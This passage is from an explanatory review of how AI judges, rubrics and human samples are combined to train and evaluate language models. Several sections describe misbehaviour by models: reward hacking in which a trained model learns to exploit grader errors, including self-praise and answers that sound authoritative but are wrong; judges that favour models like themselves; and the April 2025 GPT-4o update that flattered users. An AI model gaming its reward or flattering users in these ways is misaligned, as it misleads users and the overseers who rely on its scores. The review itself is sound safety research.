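None of these training experiments kept total spending equal, though a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels of each kind to buy. Lee and colleagues matched the number of pairs, Sharma and colleagues matched the prompts, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues matched the number of human labels in their two mixed designs.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out the best division for a related problem. Two AI models each guess a score for every item at no cost. For 1 unit of money, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price, ρ, a person works out the true score. A budget B then limits the numbers bought:

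ρ × true scores + comparisons ≤ B.

If a true score costs 5 and a comparison costs 1, a budget of 1,000 buys 200 true scores, or 120 true scores and 400 comparisons. Comparisons are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. Dong and colleagues prove that the plan always needs a reasonable share of true scores. If both AI models rate a request as more polite than it is, picking the closer guess still leaves an error in the same direction. The method also uses existing information about each item, including the two AI guesses, to decide which items people should look at.

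They tried it on requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia to estimate how cautious wording relates to politeness. Their way of dividing the budget gave much more precise estimates than simpler plans that spent the same amount. But this is statistical correction of AI labels, which has its own section, and it doesn't show how a developer should divide money to train a better chatbot. RLHF needs only the gap between two answers' scores, so it may not need the true scores.

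### From judging cases to writing rules

Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions influences every label it gives, while a human rater influences only the pairs they label. Lee and colleagues had the same AI judge the same pairs of summaries under two sets of instructions, and people preferred the summaries of the model trained on the labels from the more detailed set. But when the AI judged answers for helpfulness, detailed instructions left its agreement with people almost unchanged, at 67.6% compared with 67.8%.

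Written rules can be very general or very specific. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes an AI judge that needs only a phrase such as "best for humanity". The judge first answers the question itself, then criticises the other answers by comparing them with its own, and finally picks one. Models trained on its choices did well on standard tests. But such a short phrase gives very little guidance, so the choice depends mostly on the AI's own idea of a good answer. Anthropic's constitution gives more guidance because its developers wrote separate principles for different kinds of harm.

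A rubric is more specific still. Lambert describes rubrics as AI feedback tailored to each prompt. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a nine-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape. An expert might write these criteria and points:

- It says that the Sun lights half of the Moon (4 points).
- It says that we see different parts of the lit half as the Moon goes round the Earth (3 points).
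- It uses words a nine-year-old would know (2 points).
- It suggests a way to see this at home, such as with a lamp and a ball (1 point).

An AI judge checks each criterion separately. An answer that meets all but the second gets 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. Unlike a preference label, the rubric records why one answer is better than another.

Rubrics are useful mainly where no program can check the answer. Lambert separates preference training, which he says mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, from training with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics problems with a known answer and code that has to pass tests, because a program can give the reward and neither a person nor an AI has to judge each answer. An explanation of the Moon's phases has parts that are right or wrong, but no program can look up whether it explains them well to a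 child.

The AI judge can apply only the rules it gets, so their wording matters. For example, the teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter reversed far fewer of the AI's judgements on the assignment with the clearer rubric.

Writing a good rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, which gives developers a reason to have an AI draft the rubrics too. Skywork already did something similar. For each pair of answers, a language model listed the qualities users would want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two. People corrected the guidelines for pairs in the gold set, but for the other pairs the AI judges relied on guidelines that no person had edited.

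A gap in the rules affects every answer the judge scores. The rubric for the Moon question doesn't mention the common mistake of thinking that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. An answer could describe the Moon's orbit correctly, add that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon each month, and still get full marks. A person comparing it with another answer might well notice the mistake. If nobody reads the answers, the model can keep making it throughout training, and may even learn to exploit such gaps (reward hacking). Developers who move people from judging answers to writing rules therefore still need some of them to read what the trained model writes.

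## Evaluating models with an AI judge and a small human sample

After training a model, a developer needs to know how often its answers are good enough. An AI judge can check them all cheaply, but the acceptance rate it gives can be badly wrong. In an experiment reported in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge first read a few example verdicts. When most were acceptances, it accepted about 82% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than people did. Collecting more verdicts from that judge would have made its acceptance rate more precise without correcting this bias.

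As described earlier, people's verdicts on a random sample of the answers can correct that average.

### The corrected estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They point out that survey statisticians already had the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator. For a pass rate it is

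corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge passes 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. People also judge 500 answers, with these results:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 300 | 60 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 120 |

On the sample, the judge passes 72% of answers and people pass 64%, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from its 70% pass rate on all the answers gives a corrected rate of 62%. This is lower than people's 64% because the sampled answers seem to be slightly better than average, since the judge passed 72% of them but only 70% of all the answers. People would probably have passed a little less than 64% of the rest.

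The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's errors) / *n* + (variance of the judge's verdicts) / *N*,

where *n* is the number of answers people judge and *N* the number the AI judges. An error counts as +1 if the judge wrongly passes an answer (12% of the sample), −1 if it wrongly fails one (4%) and 0 if it agrees with people. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08² = 0.154, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by 500 and 10,000 and adding gives 0.00033. The square root is the standard error, about 1.8 points.

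With the human sample alone, the variance is 0.64 × 0.36 / 500 = 0.00046 and the standard error is 2.1 points. People would have to judge about 700 answers to reach a standard error of 1.8 points without the AI. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 58.4% to 65.6% with the correction and from 59.8% to 68.2% with the human sample alone.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human verdicts. If the AI judged 100,000 answers instead of 10,000, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 745 human labels alone, which is hardly more precise than before.

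If the judge is poor enough, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by taking a weighted average of the corrected rate and the rate from the human labels alone. The better the judge's verdicts track people's, the more weight the corrected rate gets. In the example, the best weight for the corrected rate is 0.66. This gives an estimate of 62.7%, which is about as precise with 500 human labels as an estimate from 830 human labels without the judge.

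The weight also has to be estimated from data, and using the same small human sample to set the weight and calculate the result makes the result look more certain than it is. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that confidence intervals calculated this way contained the true value less often than intervals from human labels alone. Using one part of the sample to set the weight for the other part largely solved the problem.

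### When the sample can correct the judge

The sample that people check has to be random. If they checked only the answers on which the judge was least confident, the gap they found between their scores and the judge's would apply only to answers of that kind. A school that sends examiners the essays that the AI marked with low confidence therefore can't use those essays alone to correct the AI's average mark for the year group. It also needs a random sample, or it has to adjust for how it chose the essays.

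The judge also has to stay the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its judge changed partway through data collection and began to call more citations fabricated. A sample was judged again to measure the mistakes, but with about 62 items in each experimental condition, the study couldn't rule out that the change had affected some conditions more than others. A developer who compares this month's model with last month's faces the same risk if the judge's provider has updated it in between.

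Some researchers instead try to remove a judge's known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, without a fresh human sample. But people may also have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that human scores for a set of machine-written summaries also rose with length, and that correcting the judge for length lowered its success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A human sample avoids this problem because it measures the judge's total error, whatever the cause.

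Another approach, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to build the judge's two error rates into the estimate. In the example the judge passes 94% of the answers that people pass and 33% of those that people fail. In the simplest version of this approach, the true rate *x* has to satisfy

0.94*x* + 0.33(1 − *x*) = 0.70,

which gives about 61%. The result is close to the other estimates, but it relies on the two rates being the same in the sample and in the other answers.

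### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels a correction of this kind can ever save. They first proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method using the same data has a lower variance than the weighted estimate with the best weight. Its benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The human sample can do the work of at most

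1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels, even if the AI judges an unlimited number of answers. In the example ρ² is 0.42, so 500 labels can never do the work of more than about 860.

Their main result concerns models that are at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, and the model's accuracy is at least as high as the judge's agreement rate, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

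A good model has few failures, and a judge that makes as many errors as the model can't identify them reliably. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives the right verdict on 90. At best, the judge catches all ten failures, and its ten mistakes are good answers that it wrongly fails. Half of the answers it fails are real failures, and the factor is 1.8. If it misses five failures and wrongly fails five good answers, the factor drops to 1.25. If it passes everything, it is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information.

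The theorem assumes that people's verdicts are correct and that people judge a simple random sample. Sampling separately from different kinds of question could do somewhat better, but in their tests on strong models, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw it reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. They also proved a similar limit for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict.

The condition about accuracy matters more. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's is informative only if judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. Checking a timetable for clashes is far easier than making the timetable, so a judge could be right much more often than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the human sample by at most four.

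The worked example doesn't meet the condition either. The judge is wrong on 16% of the answers, while the model fails on 36%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a factor above 2, but the actual ceiling is 1.7. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

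It can also be much lower. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' scores with ratings from workers and found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula above, 500 ratings combined with AI scores would give an estimate only as precise as fewer than 550 ratings alone. In the study's tests, adding the AI scores typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged. Rescaling the scores removed their average bias, but a constant that didn't depend on the judge removed it about as well.

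The limit isn't peculiar to AI. Dorner and colleagues note that it applies just as well to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

### Correcting AI labels during training

The same subtraction can correct a model's training. Instead of pooling human and AI labels, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort the training loss. Their method builds on DPO but changes the loss to

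corrected loss = average loss on the AI's labels − average of (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human label),

where the second average covers only the pairs that people labelled.

Suppose the model in training gives a 70% chance that answer A is better than answer B. If the label is A, the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and if it is B, the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. When the AI and the person both choose A, the bracket is zero and the loss doesn't change. When the AI chooses A and the person chooses B, the bracket is 0.36 − 1.20 = −0.84, and subtracting it raises the loss. Training can then lower the loss by moving the model toward B. If the AI has labelled 10,000 pairs and people 2,000, each human correction counts as much as five AI labels, because it stands for similar mistakes on pairs that no person checked.

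If a different model wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs, the method also gives more weight to pairs that the current source of answers is likely to produce. The better the AI judge, the fewer human labels the method needs. Under the bound Xia and colleagues derive, it needs about a quarter as many with a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs as with one that disagrees on 40%.

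For the main tests, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in sets of preference data to imitate an AI judge, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows each trained model's win rate, against the starting model in the first row and against reference answers in the others.

| Task | Labels pooled | Corrected loss | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
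| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Chat answers | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction undid most of the harm from the flipped labels. However, random flips are easier to correct than a real judge's biases, which favour particular kinds of answer.

A further test used a small language model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of the human. The two agreed on 62% of chat pairs. The corrected model won 79% of its comparisons, compared with 72% with pooled labels and 84% when the larger model supplied every label. A related method was tested on summaries, where the two judges agreed on 78% of pairs. There, the correction gained only 1.4 points over pooling, and giving the better labels extra weight gained another three points.

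These results support correction over pooling, but they don't show that the AI labels were worth having. Xia and colleagues did not train a model on the restored fifth of the labels alone, which is what a developer with a small set of human labels would otherwise do. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews and language models judged everything else, so no people evaluated the finished models.

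### Experts and an automated grader in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of whether models can do professional work. The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and ends in a product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file, whose quality cannot be judged with an answer key.

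OpenAI therefore had experts compare the products for 220 of the tasks. An expert from the occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. The expert usually didn't know which came from a person, but some models had a recognisable style, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its products. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of its comparisons.

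Few outsiders could pay for that, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader to compare work products as an expert would. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheaper proxy but not a full substitute, and they still recommend comparison by experts. They also had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts at a task, where a wrong choice only means that a better attempt goes unused.

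An outside group could combine the two by running the grader on every task and paying experts to judge a random sample, but the gain would be small. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons, there are no ties, and the grader's mistakes are evenly balanced. Agreement of 66% then means a correlation of 0.32, so 100 expert comparisons combined with the grader's verdicts would be as informative as at most 111 expert comparisons alone. Using a second expert's verdicts instead of the grader's would raise that only to 121, because experts disagree so often about single cases that nobody's verdict is a good guide to another expert's.

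In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians write a rubric for each conversation and a model checks the answers against it. The model can still misread an answer and, as with the rubric on the Moon's phases, a mistake that no criterion covers may not lower the score. Physicians could look for both kinds of mistake by reviewing a random sample of the answers, provided they judged each answer as a whole as well as against the criteria.

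### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. GDPval's grader falls 5 percentage points short of that standard, but this understates the gap because tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. When agreement is corrected for chance, as it is for exam markers, it is 0.32 between the grader and experts and 0.42 among experts.

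The gap can also be expressed in mistakes. The calculation used earlier for people who compared summaries assumes that there is a right answer and that mistakes are independent. Under those assumptions, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it makes roughly 40% more mistakes than an expert. A grader that matched the experts' 71% would be only about as accurate as one expert.

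A panel of experts is also more accurate than one expert. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three experts is right 92% of the time. Asking an AI judge three times doesn't have this effect, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that taking the majority of five verdicts raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, although that judge was too inaccurate for voting to help much.

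A judge's rate of agreement with people is an even weaker guide to its bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers, as the one in MT-Bench did, could set a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. If the error can raise one model's score and lower another's, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, so agreement would have to be above 99% to guarantee their order on its own.

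A judge can even reverse the ranking. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the judge gets 84 right, and use its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 84 right and 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right and 10 more. Each time a model is right where the judge is wrong, it loses a mark. Model A therefore scores 96 and model B scores 90, although B is better. (Judges that favour models like themselves add a further distortion, which matters most when a model trains against them.)

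In GDPval, experts found that Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A grader that gave a little too much credit for layout would raise Claude's score and lower GPT-5's, but it might agree with experts overall exactly as often as a grader without this bias. To detect the bias, OpenAI would have to compare the win rates from the grader and the experts for each model separately.

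If that check comes out well, expert-level agreement is a reasonable basis for letting an AI replace one of several experts, or for using it to choose between drafts during development. The next evaluation still needs experts, though. The 66% was measured on work by 2025 models, and a stronger model may make mistakes that the grader has never had to recognise. Evaluators have to measure agreement again on the new model's work, which takes another random sample and more hours from experts.

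## What happens to a grader's errors when a model is trained against them

GDPval uses its grader only to measure finished models. When a developer instead uses a grader's scores as the reward in training, the model learns to write more of any kind of bad answer the grader overrates. The grader's accuracy on answers from before training is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the trained model writes.

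Suppose a grader gives a model's answers 0, 1 or 2 points and passes anything with at least 1. Half the answers are good and get 1 point. Another 45% are plainly bad and get 0. The last 5% are also bad, but they sound so authoritative that the grader gives them 2. The grader therefore correctly passes or fails 95% of the answers.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training would multiply an answer's probability by the same factor for every extra point, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. A weaker penalty makes this factor larger. With a factor of 3, the shares of 50, 45 and 5 become 50 × 3 = 150, 45 and 5 × 9 = 45. Good answers then make up 150 of the total 240, or about 63%.

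| Factor per point | Good | Plainly bad | Bad but authoritative | Average score | Grader right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.60 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 19% | 19% | 1.00 | 81% |
| 10 | 48% | 4% | 48% | 1.44 | 52% |
| 30 | 25% | 1% | 74% | 1.74 | 26% |

At first, training does what the developer wanted, because it mostly removes plainly bad answers. Later, bad answers that sound authoritative replace good ones, because the grader's mistakes have something in common that the model can reproduce. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

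The accuracy figure can also be too high before any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects. In the same work, a program searched for instructions that would raise another model's score from the judge, without training that model. The program raised the measured pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adding stock phrases that the judge scored highly but that contributed nothing to the reasoning.

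### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

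They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two give every answer the same probability. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality is

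best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*).

A larger α makes quality rise faster with optimisation, and a larger β makes the reward model's errors reduce that gain sooner. In best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). In reinforcement learning, it peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 3, the choice is from about 22,000 answers, and the gain falls to 0.75.

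Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. The standard defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it did not improve the true quality that the model reached at a given distance from that start. It worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

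More labels help slowly. In an update of these experiments, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K the limit on the divergence. Once K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 labels to a million doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 40%. A developer should therefore let the model drift further only in proportion to log M. The theory assumes that the pairs were chosen without any information about the quality of the answers, so it does not cover labels that people add later in response to what the model has learned.

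In both studies, the "true" quality came from another model. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, and that their curves leave out this second source of error.

### Training against AI judges and rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same problem with AI graders that check answers against rubrics. At Scale AI, they trained a small open model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies regraded the answers, but its judgements were never used to calculate the reward.

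Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited about 10% of them. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of the new medical credits at the first check and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The initial 10% isn't directly comparable because it was a share of all criteria, but a developer who saw it would have had little warning that most of the later apparent progress on medical questions would be false.

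The stronger grader agreed with the panel 92% of the time before training. With this grader, the panel rejected 15–21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic.

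The rubrics remained a problem even with a better grader. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on verifying facts or avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the decline, though they did not test this by training with different rubrics.

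The panel also consisted of AI models. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but this agreement was measured on single criteria, and no people compared the final answers. Each configuration had only one training run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the error themselves, so they didn't need a reference panel. They added 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and used the original score, without the bonus, to measure quality. In six of eight settings, the model learned to get the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the original score stalled or fell.

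Training with a bonus for self-praise could leave a model worse than no training at all. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The harm did not always show up in scores from a different AI judge. In another run with the same bonus, the model's score for following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general test that uses an AI judge, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

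The model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones. In the slowest case, a check at step 400 would have found nothing wrong.

Some developers try to make the reward harder to exploit without adding people. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and it cites another method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each step. Both methods could help with known weaknesses in a rubric, but an AI judge applying the repaired rubric can still misread the answers.

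### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge is likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Many studies have also found that AI judges favour their own answers. Using a different model as the judge seems an obvious remedy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a different model is different enough to avoid this bias.

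A statistic called CAPA measures how similar two models' mistakes are. It has the same form as the kappa used for exam markers, but the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and every question has four options. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

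Nine AI judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

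Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. They can't say that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without changing its abilities. When a weaker model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger one improved more if the two made different mistakes.

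It is less clear how much of this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges may pass their own wrong answers partly because the questions are hard for them. It proposes testing whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more often than it prefers an equally capable model's wrong answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with other AI judges' scores, and finds that the style of the answers affects the bias. The difference between favouritism and difficulty matters to someone repairing a judge, but a model in training can exploit mistakes from either cause.

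Similar mistakes also reduce the value of using several judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then the average of their verdicts is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 judges. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers.

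| Panel | Average judge right | Error correlation | Counts as | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 judges | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 judges | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 judges | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 judges | 91.5% |

A panel that counts as more judges may not be more accurate, because the extra judges may be much worse. On this set, the three leading models beat the panel of eleven, but on a set of safety questions the eleven scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same company shared more errors, so choosing judges from several companies may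 now help less than it did.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, the panel beat each of its judges, even though its 21 judging configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

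These figures come from answers that nobody had optimised against the judges. Training would reward a model most for answers that several judges overrate at once, and shared errors make such answers easier to find.

### When the reward comes from people

People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Three forecasters count as 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and as 2.1 at 0.2. In Kohli's data, human annotators also counted as more independent votes than the AI judges did, though the answer key was the annotators' own majority vote.

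But people share biases too, and a model can learn to exploit them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A much larger example occurred with ChatGPT in April 2025.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

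The automated evaluations before the release showed no problems, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

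The user trial was a weak check on the user ratings, because both measured whether people liked the answers. If people like being flattered, a model that flatters them does well on both. The expert testers were also human, but they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and their impressions were not part of the reward.

This is a single case, and the account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

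### Where to use people during training

One way to add people is to have them label the model's new answers as training goes on and then train a new reward model. If the model has learned to sound authoritative when it is wrong, the new pairs will include such answers, and careful raters can mark them down. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If *k* rounds of fresh labels divide the distance *d* equally, the final quality is higher by

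β*d* log *k*.

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither these assumptions nor the predicted gain. Fresh labels also repeat any bias that the raters share, so more thumbs-up ratings from the same users would probably not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering them.

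A developer could instead keep human verdicts for audits. People would periodically judge a random sample of the model's latest answers, and the developer would stop training if quality fell while the reward kept rising. In the earlier example of a corrected pass rate, 500 human verdicts had a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two audits of that size has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 6 points would be fairly clear. In the table at the start of this section, the share of good answers falls by 15 points between factors of 3 and 10. Two such audits would almost certainly detect that fall but could easily miss one of 2 points.

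As in an evaluation, each new version of the model needs a new random sample. The audit's verdicts can later become training labels, but any bias the auditors have then enters the reward, and the next audit by the same people may not detect its effects. Using audits to choose the best of many versions of a model causes a milder form of the same problem, because it favours versions that the auditors happen to overrate.

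The third option is a check, by people or by an AI, that never becomes part of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with their AI panel. When they trained with the weaker grader, the panel's scores stopped improving partway through, while the grader's own scores kept rising to the end. Developers could therefore have used the panel's scores to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that takes fewer resources to compute, which compares how likely the model is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. It peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run. But an AI panel can miss errors that it shares with the grader, and the second signal would not reveal a fault in the rubric.

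None of these training experiments used people for the audits or the separate checks, and none compared the three options at the same cost. The best evidence for a human check that is kept out of the reward is still the GPT-4o case, where the testers noticed something but could not stop the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns of this kind, even when user trials look good.

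## Where the comparison between students and AI models fails

The Google DeepMind researchers who design AI help for human raters count education among the fields their work can learn from. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) goes further by adapting models of feedback from educational research to language models. In its framework, for instance, a student's prior knowledge becomes the model's size and initial training. The paper focuses mainly on what feedback should contain. Neither group asks whether classroom evidence can settle the choice between adding an AI judge alongside human raters and replacing them with one, so any such conclusion is an inference from separate studies of students and of models.

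Inferences between education and AI training are safest when they concern the judge, because a teacher marking an essay and a rater comparing two chatbot answers do much the same job.

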